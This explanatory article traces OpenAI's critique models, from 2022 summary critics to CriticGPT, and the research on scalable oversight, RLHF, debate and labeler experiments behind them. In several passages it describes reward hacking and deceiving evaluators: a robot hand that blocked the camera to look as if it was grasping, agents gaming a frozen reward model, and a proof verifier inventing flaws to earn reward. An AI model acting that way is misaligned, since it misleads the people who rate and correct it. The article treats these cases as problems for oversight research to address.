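# OpenAI's critique models, from summaries in 2022 to CriticGPT in 2024

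## What problem were critique models meant to solve?

Critique models, or critics, are language models that point out flaws in an answer, usually one that another language model wrote. Each comment is called a critique. OpenAI first described such models in June 2022, when they commented on summaries of short texts. CriticGPT, which comments on computer code, followed in June 2024, and by December 2025 an automated reviewer was checking every proposed code change at OpenAI. The company built the first two for labelers, the people it pays to write, rate and compare model outputs. Labelers' judgments shape how a model like ChatGPT behaves, so a flaw they overlook can end up in the model.

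### How human ratings train a model

Developers use the ratings to train the model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. For many tasks nobody can write a formula for the score, so RLHF derives it from human ratings.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives the example of teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip. The robot began by moving at random. From time to time, a person watched two clips of it and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The algorithm used these choices to fit a reward model, which predicts human judgments, and trained the robot to score well on it. It then showed the person new pairs of clips, mostly those where it was least sure which was better, and repeated the process. The robot learned to backflip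 from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time.

ChatGPT's training cycle has the same parts. Labelers compare responses to a prompt, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and reinforcement learning pushes ChatGPT towards responses with high predicted ratings. The reward model stands in for the labelers because they could never read everything ChatGPT writes during training. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes this approach as separating what a system should achieve from how to achieve it. The person teaching the robot doesn't need to know how to do a backflip, but does need to recognise one.

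That requirement is the weak point. In another of the 2017 experiments, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators thought it had succeeded and rewarded it. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a case in summarization. OpenAI had asked labelers only to make sure that summaries were accurate. The labelers preferred sentences copied wholesale from the source text, and the models learned to copy. According to *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a later paper on this kind of failure, RLHF can reward a system for doing bad things that look better to evaluators than they are.

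Occasional carelessness is less harmful. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) points out that the noise it causes averages out with enough training data. More data doesn't correct a blind spot that labelers share, because every additional comparison repeats it. An error in the reward model alone is also easier to correct. Leike and colleagues show Atari agents, trained against a frozen reward model, whose predicted score kept rising while their real game score plummeted. Fresh human feedback can correct that because a person watching the game can see that the agent is playing badly, but asking the same person again doesn't help if that person is the one being fooled.

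OpenAI expected the problem to grow because ChatGPT's mistakes become subtler as it becomes more accurate. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) calls the resulting difficulty for raters a fundamental limitation of RLHF. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that help people evaluate outputs too difficult for them to judge unaided.

### A model that helps the rater

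OpenAI fixed the problem with the robot hand by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. It did not change the learning algorithm. A critic is meant to help evaluators of text and code in a similar way, by pointing out wrong facts or bugs that they might miss.

Suppose someone asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers, or `None` if the list is empty, and a model answers:

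```python
def median(values):
    values = sorted(values)
    return values[len(values) // 2]
```

A labeler who tests the median function on `[3, 1, 2]` gets 2, which is right, and may well give the answer a high rating. A critique could point out that the function returns 3 for `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, when the median is 2.5. The labeler can confirm this in a few seconds and no longer has to think of testing a list with an even number of items, which was the hard part.

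The approach depends on that difference in effort. The key assumption in Saunders and colleagues is that evaluating the assistance is simpler than evaluating the original answer. For example, verifying a stated bug is easier than finding bugs. Leike and colleagues make the broader, more familiar assumption that judging work is easier than doing it "for many tasks we want to solve". They concede that checking a bare "yes" to a hard question can take as much work as answering the question, but argue that checking is easier again once the system also has to explain its answer. Saunders and colleagues give a harder case, in which the helper's task never gets simpler than the original one. Judging a plan for climate change may raise complex economic questions, and answering those may in turn require predictions about the effects of climate change. The assumption therefore has to be justified for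 each kind of task, and code seems well suited to it.

Critics also make false claims. A critique of the median function might include the false claim that it changes the caller's original list. A labeler has to know Python to see that `sorted` makes a new list instead. Precision is the share of reported problems that are real, and recall is the share of real problems that the critic reports. The function above has two real problems: it mishandles even-length lists and crashes on an empty list. A critic that reports only the first has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%. A critic that reports both and adds the false claim about the caller's list has a recall of 100% and a precision of 67%. Which critic is more useful depends on how much harm missed bugs and false alarms do. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), the paper on CriticGPT, uses precision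 and recall informally in this sense.

### Recursive reward modelling, debate and book summaries

The idea of using models to help raters is older than critique models. Leike and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, proposed building up this help in stages, which they called recursive reward modelling. People first train an agent on a task they can judge alone. That agent then helps them evaluate a second agent on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. Their example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every rating would take far too long, so helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar and report how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing a novel, and people can train the helpers with ordinary ratings. Leike and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses. If the helpers leave some aspect of the novel unchecked, the novelist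 may develop it in an arbitrary direction. Nobody knew, either, whether small mistakes by one agent would lead to larger mistakes in the next. A critic is a helper of this kind, and the next stage would be a second critic that checks the first one's critiques.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two models to argue against each other. Both answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Each model is rewarded only for winning. For example, when asked where to go on holiday, one says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. At each turn the judge learns something they might not have thought of, and the exchange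 follows a single line of argument instead of listing every consideration. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can settle whether this holds in a given setting. In their own first experiment, the judge was an image classifier instead of a human, and it saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When two agents competed to convince it, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. A critique is roughly the shortest possible debate, with an answer, one objection and a verdict.

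OpenAI tried assisted evaluation on a long task before it trained critics. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3, a large language model, to summarise whole novels. The model summarised short sections of a book, then summarised those summaries, and continued until one summary covered everything. Labelers could judge the results quickly without having read the books. People find it much easier to evaluate a book summary when they have chapter summaries, according to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022). The model's summaries were sensible, but they matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books. A labeler who compares the final summary with chapter summaries also can't notice an event that the chapter summaries left out. A critic that reads the source text could point out the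 missing event.

### The analogy with complexity theory

In an appendix, Saunders and colleagues give a more abstract argument for critiques, which builds on the debate proposal. It borrows from computational complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers to solve. They treat the human as an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. They treat the model as having unlimited computing power. They then ask which problems the two can solve together when H is the only source of training signal.

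| What people contribute | Form of the problem | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations of the task | H(q) | P |
| Evaluations of the model's answers | ∃x H(q, x) | NP / co-NP |
| Evaluations assisted by critiques | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | second level of the polynomial hierarchy |

In the first row, the model imitates people, so it can learn to answer a question q only if people can answer it themselves. The corresponding complexity class is P, the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve.

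In the second row, the model proposes an answer x and people only check it. NP contains the problems where a "yes" has a proof that H can check quickly, and co-NP contains those where a "no" has one. For example, finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take very long, but anybody can check a proposed route by following it. Ordinary RLHF is at this level. As Leike and colleagues noted in 2018, complexity theorists widely believe that P and NP differ, and this lends some support to the view that checking is often easier than solving.

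The third row adds the critic. The formula describes an answer x that withstands every possible critique y, with H judging one critique at a time. In the median example, x is the program and y is a list on which it might fail. No labeler can try every list, but if a strong critic searches for the most damaging one and H finds that the program handles it correctly, the program is right on all of them. One good counterexample is likewise enough to show that a program is wrong. Saunders and colleagues regard critiques as an especially natural form of assistance because solving a problem at this level essentially means determining whether an answer exists that has no recognisable critique.

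Critiques of critiques lead to the third level, and each further round adds another level. Irving and colleagues showed that if the number of rounds can grow polynomially, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that such debates can decide the same problems even if the judge consults the transcript only a number of times proportional to the logarithm of the problem's size.

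This argument is an analogy and proves nothing about people. Unlike H, a real labeler gets tired and can be swayed by wording. The formula also covers every possible critique, while a real labeler sees only a handful, from a critic that may have missed the fatal flaw. Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only" and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. The argument does give a reason to hope that a person with a critic could supervise work they couldn't supervise alone, but it took experiments to find out whether real labelers and models behave that way.

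### From summaries to code review

The experiments began in June 2022 with a paper by Saunders and colleagues, in which labelers who saw model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries. The paper was a proof of concept on an easy task, since people need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary of this kind.

*Our approach to alignment research*, published on 24 August 2022, set out OpenAI's plan for alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend. The plan had three pillars: training models on human feedback, training models to assist human evaluation, and eventually training models to do alignment research. Critiques belonged to the second pillar, whose main direction was recursive reward modelling. The third pillar depended on the second because people would have to review the research that the models produced. OpenAI also warned that assistance could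 amplify subtle biases in the assistant, and announced that it was preparing coding tasks too difficult for people to evaluate reliably without help.

OpenAI's scalable oversight team introduced CriticGPT in June 2024. The team was part of superalignment, an effort OpenAI announced in July 2023 to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people are safe. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT with RLHF, largely on code in which labelers had planted bugs.

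*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 1 December 2025) describes a code reviewer that can search a whole repository and run the code, and that gives up some recall for higher precision. Trębacz had also worked on CriticGPT. According to the post, CriticGPT helped shape the reviewer's methods but was not suitable for deployment in practice.

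## How did OpenAI train a model to criticise summaries?

OpenAI's 2022 critic was a language model trained to imitate the comments of labelers, who read summaries and wrote down what was wrong with them. The same model also learned to write summaries, predict whether a summary had a flaw, and judge whether a critique was good.

### Topic-based summarization

The summaries were topic-based, meaning each covered one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story or the history of a church. Saunders and colleagues had started with question answering and ordinary summaries, but a critic has little to examine in an answer without an explanation. Topic-based summaries are largely self-explanatory, which made the experiments simpler. A labeler can also check them against the passage without outside research.

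Labelers wrote over 6,000 questions about more than 2,000 passages. The passages were short stories, Wikipedia articles and other web pages (mostly news). Most had fewer than 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 1,500 words. The instructions ruled out questions that a keyword search could answer. A good answer also had to contain significant information that a general summary of the passage would leave out. Labelers typically included one question about something the passage didn't cover, and the right answer to that question was a blank.

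### The Minecraft example

Saunders and colleagues illustrate their tasks with a story about a quiet king who does things himself instead of giving orders. The story's last words reveal that he is "Minecraft Steve", a character from the video game Minecraft. The question calls for a summary of the story's setting.

| Task | Input | Output | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base task | Passage and question | An answer | A medieval kingdom with a good and active king |
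| Critiqueability | The same, plus the answer | Whether the answer contains any flaw | Yes |
| Critique | The same, plus the answer | A comment that points out a flaw | "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." |
| Helpfulness | The same, plus the answer and the critique | Whether the critique is valid and useful | Yes |
| Conditional refinement | The same, plus the answer and the critique | A new answer that addresses the critique | The kingdom is now "in the video game Minecraft" |

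The model also learned to improve an answer without seeing a critique, a task called direct refinement. Comparing these revisions with ones made using a critique shows whether critiques help a model revise its own work.

### Three rounds of data collection

The team collected its data in three rounds, because a model had to write answers before anyone could criticise them. After each round, the team trained a new model on all the data collected so far.

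In the first round, which covered the base task, labelers read a passage, came up with one to eight questions about it and answered them. A model trained on these answers then wrote the summaries for the second round.

In the second round, labelers saw several model-written answers to each question. They ranked the answers, rated each from 1 to 7 and wrote critiques of its flaws, roughly from the most to the least serious. Each critique had to make a single, specific point, so "This answer could be better" was not acceptable. Labelers also rated each flaw as minor, medium, major or critical, with each level meant to be about twice as severe as the one below.

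For topic-based summaries, they also chose a category. Coverage critiques point out missing information, as in the Minecraft example. Accuracy critiques point out false statements, such as the claim in one summary that a city was using a Navy hospital ship to move people away from coronavirus hotspots. Coherence critiques point out confusing or poor writing, and a fourth category is for everything else. Coverage is the hardest to judge, because a short summary always leaves something out. A former colleague of the OpenAI team gave a typical example when sharing the paper on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research. One critique was that a summary of a sports tournament didn't name the winners. Naming them would make the summary more informative but longer, and the former colleague noted that it was unclear how to trade length against detail.

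When labelers wrote refinements, they wrote one for each critique, each building on the one before, so an answer with two critiques went through two revisions. The team assumed that the last revision was flawless and that every earlier version was flawed, so this one answer produced three critiqueability labels. They also counted an answer without critiques as flawless. These assumptions saved a lot of work, but flaws that labelers overlooked, which critics are supposed to help catch, entered the data as evidence that the answer was good.

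In the third round, the model wrote the critiques. Labelers saw 8 to 16 of them for each answer and marked which ones were helpful. They could add their own if they thought of a better one.

These judgments were noisy. When labelers compared two critiques, they agreed on which was better only about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared answers. In a random sample that Saunders and colleagues published, a labeler accepted the critique that an answer "could mention the Transitioners", a term from the story, but rejected the critique that it "should mention the Transitioners". The approach assumes that critiques are easier to judge than answers. The agreement rates neither support nor refute this, since two people can agree that both critiques are valid and still disagree about which matters more.

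The final training set for topic-based summarization contained 15,277 critiques, 14,323 refinements, 31,279 critiqueability labels and 41,724 helpfulness judgments. The team also kept its earlier question-answering and summarization data, which added 19,194 critiques but no helpfulness judgments. OpenAI released the data, and other researchers soon used it to train their own critics.

### Training by imitation

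The team started with five models of varying capability, each pretrained to predict the next token in a large body of text. It then fine-tuned each one with supervised learning. The model was given an input, such as a passage with a question and an answer, and learned to predict what the labeler had written in response. The team masked out everything else so that the model learned to imitate the labeler's critique and not the flawed summary above it. Each model went through the data once.

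OpenAI trained a single model on all the tasks together. A separate, weaker critic might have missed flaws simply because its reading comprehension was worse than that of the model that wrote the summary. With joint training, the same model answers questions and writes critiques, so Saunders and colleagues expected the critic to have whatever knowledge of mistakes the answering model had. Joint training doesn't guarantee that the critiques will express this knowledge, and the researchers studied separately whether they do.

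In *RL4F*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023) instead trained a small critic, partly on OpenAI's released critiques, to comment on the outputs of a version of GPT-3 more than 200 times its size, which they left unchanged. A separate critic takes less compute to train and works with models that outsiders can't modify. They first trained the critic to imitate critiques, then used reinforcement learning to reward critiques that led GPT-3 to revise its output to overlap more with a reference text. The resulting critiques are useful to GPT-3 but wouldn't necessarily help a person.

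OpenAI trained its 2022 critic to imitate labelers, without reinforcement learning. Saunders and colleagues list this among the paper's limitations, because a model trained only by imitation is unlikely to write a critique that no labeler would have written. This seriously limits a tool meant to find what labelers miss, though it can still help, since it may write a critique that only some labelers would have written. McAleese and colleagues later trained CriticGPT with RLHF. In *Critique-RL* (2025), small critics trained with reinforcement learning mostly improved another model's reasoning more than critics trained by imitation did.

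Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, ran into a problem with reinforcement learning when they trained a model to check mathematical proofs. Their verifier listed the problems in a proof and then scored it, and the training rewarded it for matching experts' scores. It could earn full reward by correctly giving a bad proof a low score while inventing the problems. They trained a second model to check whether the listed problems were real, which is close to the helpfulness task of 2022, and included its assessment in the reward. As measured by this second model, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores remained as accurate as before. As in OpenAI's work, one final model both wrote the answers and checked them.

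### From yes or no to a score

Critiqueability and helpfulness are yes-or-no questions. The model could simply answer them, but a bare "yes" hides how confident it is. Before a language model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every possible one. Saunders and colleagues read off the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" and calculated:

score = Pr[Yes] / (Pr[Yes] + Pr[No])

Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2, with the remaining 0.2 spread over other tokens. The score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Dividing by the sum removes the probability that went to irrelevant tokens. Such scores can be used to rank several answers or critiques, even if the model would say "Yes" to all of them.

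The formula is still in use. The image-search system in *OSCAR* (2026) applies it to decide whether an image matches a request. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from two options to a scale of 20 grades and averages the grades, weighted by their probabilities. On a benchmark of computer tasks, its verifier scored a successful attempt above a failed one in 73.1% of pairs with one score token and 77.5% with 20.

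The 2022 model wrote a critique even when an answer was perfect. The team had merged the critiqueability and critique tasks, so in training a critique always followed the word "Yes". To get a critique, the team supplied the "Yes" itself, and the model continued as if it had already found a flaw. This separates searching for flaws from deciding what to show people. The critiqueability score can indicate in advance whether a critique is worth requesting, and the helpfulness score can filter out bad critiques afterwards.

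In one published sample, an answer correctly listed three ways of accompanying Bach's motets, and the model gave it a critiqueability score of only 0.178. One of the forced critiques was that the answer "could be clearer in its pronoun use", although it contained no pronouns. The model made the same comment, word for word, about a summary of an unrelated story. It gave the two comments helpfulness scores of 0.030 and 0.033, and labelers rejected both.

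The helpfulness score was less reliable as an absolute measure. For a summary of a church's history, a labeler accepted seven of eight critiques, but only one of the seven scored above 0.5, so a cut-off at 0.5 would have discarded the other six. The ranking was still useful, because the rejected critique had the lowest score. In another sample, a critique that scored 0.886 was unhelpful. These are single cases from ten random samples, but they suggest that the score is better for choosing among critiques of the same answer than for deciding whether a particular critique is right.

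### Four tasks with exact answers

Saunders and colleagues could judge summaries only by the opinions of labelers, who make mistakes. They therefore added four synthetic tasks where a simple program can check whether an answer is correct and whether a critique is valid.

| Task | What the answer must contain | What a critique must state |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | The sum of two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value |
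| 3-SAT | True or false values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula | A clause that the values don't satisfy |
| Alphabetizing | A list of words in alphabetical order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbouring words in the wrong order |
| RACE | Answers to multiple-choice questions about a text, taken from reading exams | A question with a wrong answer, and the right answer |

In the addition example, the model had to add 505579 and 900050 and answered 1505629. The critique was "Digit at index 6 should be 4", counting from the right, and the correct sum is 1405629. A 3-SAT critique is just as quick to check, because anyone can confirm that a clause fails by looking up the values of its three variables.

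The team made the tasks difficult but possible for most of the models, for instance by adjusting the number of digits. Each model first learned from 100,000 correct solutions. It then trained on 100,000 critiqueability labels, half of them for wrong answers, and on 50,000 critiques of those wrong answers. Helpfulness training was unnecessary because the program could judge the critiques. Comparing models of different sizes is complicated on the synthetic tasks because each model learned from critiques of its own first-round answers, whereas all five summarization models trained on the same data.

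Tasks with exact answers are less realistic, because a critique of a sum has to name a digit and can't be vague, trivial or a matter of taste, as critiques of summaries often are.

### How the critiques compared with human ones

To test whether training on critiques helped, Saunders and colleagues compared their best critic with a model trained in the style of InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following predecessor of ChatGPT. Both started from the same pretrained model, but the InstructGPT-style model had never trained on critiques. It received either instructions alone or instructions with a few examples. Labelers judged whether each critique was helpful and, to guard against nitpicking, whether it was clearly and unambiguously so.

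The trained critic's critiques were helpful more often than those of the InstructGPT-style model, but still substantially less often than critiques by people. The InstructGPT-style model did surprisingly well without training on labelers' critiques, which suggests that it already had much of the ability to criticise. The test somewhat favoured people because it included only summaries in which they had found a flaw, leaving out those whose flaws they had missed, where a critic could help most. The critic also didn't need to match labelers to be useful to them.

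Models have since caught up with people on some much harder material. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, against 48.2% for the highest-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than that reviewer, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews contained 8.8 on average, so the models may have benefited from keeping to their strongest points. However, *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026), a survey of research on AI peer review, finds that although models do well on some parts of the job, such as structure, none consistently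 matches people on all of them, including identifying flaws and deciding which problems matter most.

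## Did the critiques help people find flaws in summaries?

Labelers who saw model-written critiques of a summary found about 50% more flaws in it than labelers who saw none. They also caught 45% of the flaws that other labelers had planted, compared with 27% without critiques. OpenAI tried to show the same benefit for labelers who compared two answers, but the effect was too small to distinguish from noise.

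### The experiment

Saunders and colleagues gave labelers a passage, a question and a topic-based summary, and asked them to write as many different critiques of the summary as they could. The researchers chose this task partly because they expected it to make the effect of assistance easiest to measure. Finding flaws is also a large part of judging an answer.

The passages had between 2,048 and 3,840 tokens, longer than any the critic had trained on. The team chose long passages to get a larger effect, since labelers can miss more in a longer text. The team noticed no decline in the quality of the critiques at this length.

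Each question came with three answers. One came from the critique model, which also wrote summaries. A single labeler wrote the other two, one honest and one meant to mislead. The misleading answers were supposed to be clearly wrong, but in ways that took readers a long time to notice. For example, they might contradict something the passage only implied, or leave out an important detail that was easy to miss. Labelers also wrote down the critiques they had in mind for each misleading answer, usually just one.

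Labelers criticised each of the three answers with and without help. Each question therefore had six conditions, with a different labeler for each, and none of the labelers had seen the passage before. Those with help saw up to eight different critiques, ordered by helpfulness scores that were visible to them. They could click a button to copy a critique into their own list and then edit it.

Labelers had no time limit. Their instructions were to read only as much of the passage as they needed, but to spend long enough to cover all possible critiques at least 90% of the time. They also rated the answer from 1 to 7 and gave each flaw a severity and a category.

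### What labelers found with help

Labelers wrote more critiques of all three kinds of answer when they had help. They criticised 78% of the model's answers with help, up from 54% without it, and their average rating of those answers fell from 5.6 to 4.9.

Most of the critiques in the assisted group came from the model. Labelers in this group adopted about as many model critiques as the unassisted group found in total, and they edited only 15.3% of the ones they adopted. The assisted group's total was about 50% larger than the unassisted group's, so assisted labelers must have written roughly half as many critiques of their own as unassisted labelers did. The model may have already listed what they would have found, or they may have searched less hard; the counts fit either explanation.

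Labelers with help took slightly longer, but only because they wrote more critiques. Each additional critique was associated with about one more minute of work.

The largest gains were in minor flaws and missing information. Labelers also found more major and critical flaws, and modestly more inaccuracies. A critic can almost always name something that a summary leaves out, so the 50% increase may partly reflect flaws that are easy to find.

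In each of two published samples, a critique added one to the count and the assisted labeler's rating was two points lower than the unassisted labeler's, but only the first critique concerned a mistake. In that sample, an honest summary of a story about a man's death called his workplace a court. The unassisted labeler found nothing wrong and gave it a 7. The assisted labeler gave it a 5 because the critic had pointed out that the men worked at a golf course. In the second sample, the model had summarised the responsibilities of the Isle of Man Treasury. The unassisted labeler again gave a 7 and the assisted labeler a 5, this time because the summary didn't mention that the Treasury is the government's finance department. That critique's helpfulness score was only 0.17.

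### Did labelers accept bad critiques?

Someone who sees eight critiques of an answer may accept a few that are wrong, which raises the number of critiques but makes the evaluation worse. The number alone doesn't show whether a critique is a valid one of a poor answer or a misleading one of a good answer.

Saunders and colleagues used the misleading answers to check the labelers' critiques. The writer of each misleading answer knew what was wrong with it, so the team asked the writer whether the other labelers had found the planted flaw and whether their remaining critiques were valid.

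| On misleading answers | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27 ± 5% | 45 ± 5% |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per answer | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Valid and novel critiques per answer | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.06 |

The margins are one standard error. The gain of 18 percentage points in planted flaws found is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. This is a relative rise of two thirds, but the paper's summary gives the increase in how often assisted labelers found the intended critiques as 50%. The margins are wide enough that the data are compatible with both figures. OpenAI repeated the 50% figure in its alignment plan that August and said that it held even for deliberately misleading summaries.

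Recall rose, while precision, the share of critiques that were valid, hardly changed. The stable precision is the best evidence that labelers were not simply clicking on everything. But because there were more critiques in total, there were also more invalid ones. The figures in the table imply an increase from about 0.23 to about 0.39 per answer.

In the last row, however, the difference in critiques that were both valid and novel is well within the margins of error, so there is little evidence here that the help led people to find flaws the answers' writers hadn't thought of.

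The rise from 27% to 45% is roughly what a second unassisted labeler would have added, but the critic took little of the labelers' time. If two labelers work separately and each has a 27% chance of finding the flaw, at least one of them will find it at most 47% of the time (1 − 0.73²). The real figure would be lower, because some flaws are harder than others and both labelers would tend to miss the same ones.

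In a sample about Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs, a critique helped a labeler find a deliberate error. The honest answer mentioned offences and the police service. To mislead, the labeler writing the altered version changed "police service" to "judges", which made the ministry appear to have authority over judges. The unassisted labeler complained about two omissions and missed the change. The assisted labeler adopted a critique that the ministry is not responsible for preventing offences by judges.

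Later research suggests that the worry about bad critiques was justified. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check whether sentences written by a language model were true. They tested ten versions of an AI assistant that showed raters different amounts of information. When raters saw the assistant's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much and repeated its mistakes. When they saw only search results and quoted evidence, the assistant improved their accuracy where it was right without reducing it where it was wrong. As raters gained practice, even the evidence stopped helping, and the versions that pushed them towards a verdict made them less accurate.

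OpenAI's 2022 interface was closer to the riskier design, because a critique is a verdict with a short explanation, and labelers saw a score next to it. But they also had the passage, and checking a summary against a passage is easier than researching a fact online. The 71% suggests that this was enough for summaries, but it provides little evidence about material that labelers cannot check so easily.

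### How hard were the planted flaws?

In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike calls the method a randomised controlled trial with perturbed answers and credits Saunders with the idea. Researchers take a real question and answer, make the answer worse in a known way, and show an evaluator only one of the two versions. They then test whether the evaluator finds the flaw more often with help. Leike recommends the method because realistic, difficult tasks rarely come with an answer key. Researchers don't need to know how good the original answer was, only that the altered one is worse.

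The method depends on flaws that are hard to find. An audience member asked whether the supposedly subtle flaws were less subtle than those in the model's own summaries, and Leike conceded that people may plant flaws that are not difficult to find. The ten published samples support this. In two of them, the misleading answer was blank, as if the passage didn't cover the topic, and a labeler who skims the passage can see that this is wrong. In a third, about a girl called Yafa, the misleading answer said that soldiers had come for her mother when they had come for her father. Both the unassisted and the assisted labeler noted this error. The assisted labeler adopted the critic's comment and marked the flaw as critical, but then rated the answer 7 out of 7, which shows how noisy the ratings could be.

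Another audience member objected that an altered answer's style might reveal the alteration, so an evaluator could spot it without understanding what was wrong. This was not much of a problem in the 2022 experiment because labelers had to state the flaw.

Leike would prefer to have AI systems plant the flaws. He argued in episode 24 of AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI risk, that such flaws would be closer to the mistakes AI systems really make. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised a deeper problem. A critic trained on people's judgments may learn to write critiques that merely sound good, and people working with it may then get better at finding things that sound like problems. Leike called this an important and valid concern. He proposed to measure it by deliberately training a deceptive model and seeing whether people with a critic could catch it.

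He had also said that planted flaws provide ground truth, if we can trust that the altered version is worse. When Filan pressed him on how anybody could know that, he withdrew the term "ground truth", but he still thought people could become very confident in a planted flaw by checking the stated reason why the new version is worse. The 2022 check has the same limit, since the authors who judged the critiques were labelers themselves and could have shared the other labelers' blind spots.

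In the main alternative to this method, non-experts evaluate answers with AI help and experts then check the result. Leike told AXRP that he liked this less because experts are sometimes wrong, and they disagree about a great deal in the tasks that interested him most, such as alignment research. People also need to know enough to use the AI's help. In preliminary experiments at OpenAI, people who couldn't program tried to find problems in code with an assistant, and Leike said "they didn't even know how to ask the right questions".

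### More critiques, quotes and comparisons

Earlier in the project, the team had varied the number of critiques that labelers saw.

| Critiques shown | Time in minutes | Critiques found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.27 ± 0.31 | 0.74 ± 0.05 |
| 4 | 5.82 ± 0.27 | 1.06 ± 0.07 |
| 8 | 6.26 ± 0.27 | 1.31 ± 0.08 |

When shown eight suggested critiques, labelers found 77% more critiques than without help, in the same time. The first four suggestions added 0.32 critiques per answer, and the next four added another 0.25. The size of the benefit therefore depends on how many suggestions people see, and the "50% more" figure applies to one particular design. The count could keep rising because the answers had many undiscovered flaws, or because labelers accepted a certain share of whatever they saw. The test had no planted flaws, so it couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

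To make critiques easier to verify, the team also retrained the model to supply quotations from the answer or the passage with each critique. When a labeler clicked on a critique, the interface highlighted the quotations, and a button scrolled to them. Labelers found no more flaws than before but saved a little under a minute. A much simpler program, which highlighted the longest strings of text shared by the critique and the passage, saved almost as much time.

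The team's first experiment gave the least encouraging result. Labelers chose the better of two answers, with or without critiques, which is closer to how RLHF works in practice. If critiques lower the ratings of both answers equally, labelers still prefer the same one and the reward model learns nothing new. The fall in ratings from 5.6 to 4.9 therefore doesn't show that critiques would have changed training.

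To measure accuracy, the team treated the combined judgment of five unassisted labelers as the truth and tested whether critiques brought a single labeler closer to it. Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement. The improvement from model-written critiques was small and within noise, though labelers worked faster with them. The team dropped this design because it took far more labeling to detect any effect.

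This is weak evidence against the critic. Labelers agreed only about 75% of the time, so a small effect would be hard to detect. Also, if all five labelers had missed a flaw, a critique that revealed it would have moved the sixth labeler away from the answer the benchmark treated as correct. Still, human-written critiques did have a measurable effect on the same test, so better critiques from the model apparently could too.

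### How far the evidence goes

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the debate proposal and used to work with the OpenAI team, assessed the paper when it came out. He thought it was probably the best published example of AI helping people evaluate AI outputs in a realistic domain, but he judged the help to be slight. He did not yet see a convincing demonstration that the approach was promising for alignment in practice. He thought the clearest test would have been to check whether critiques made people's ratings faster and more accurate, as judged by others who had read the text carefully. The abandoned experiment attempted roughly this. He considered the planted flaws the cleanest of the tests that worked, though he was not fully satisfied with how the experiment controlled for time.

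Labelers decided for themselves when to stop. Without help, they stopped after about six minutes and missed nearly three quarters of the planted flaws. Nobody tested what they would have found if they had been made to continue, so some of the critic's benefit may have come from prompting people to look again.

This matters because critics were meant to reveal flaws that all labelers miss, as well as to make up for carelessness. The critic had learned from the same pool of labelers, and Saunders and colleagues describe the result as using models to make their labelers more careful. They also acknowledge that errors in their labels may be noise from occasional carelessness. Each planted flaw was visible to at least the labeler who planted it. So the experiment shows that a critic can point out flaws that some labelers notice and others miss, but not that it can reveal flaws all of them would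 miss.

The task also left little room for critiques to help. OpenAI acknowledged that people understand topic-based summaries well and that its models were no more capable than the labelers. It may be a good sign that a critic no better than its users still helped them, but Saunders and colleagues warn that a positive result on an easy task might not hold on a harder one. The benefit could grow because people miss more flaws, or vanish because they can no longer tell good critiques from bad.

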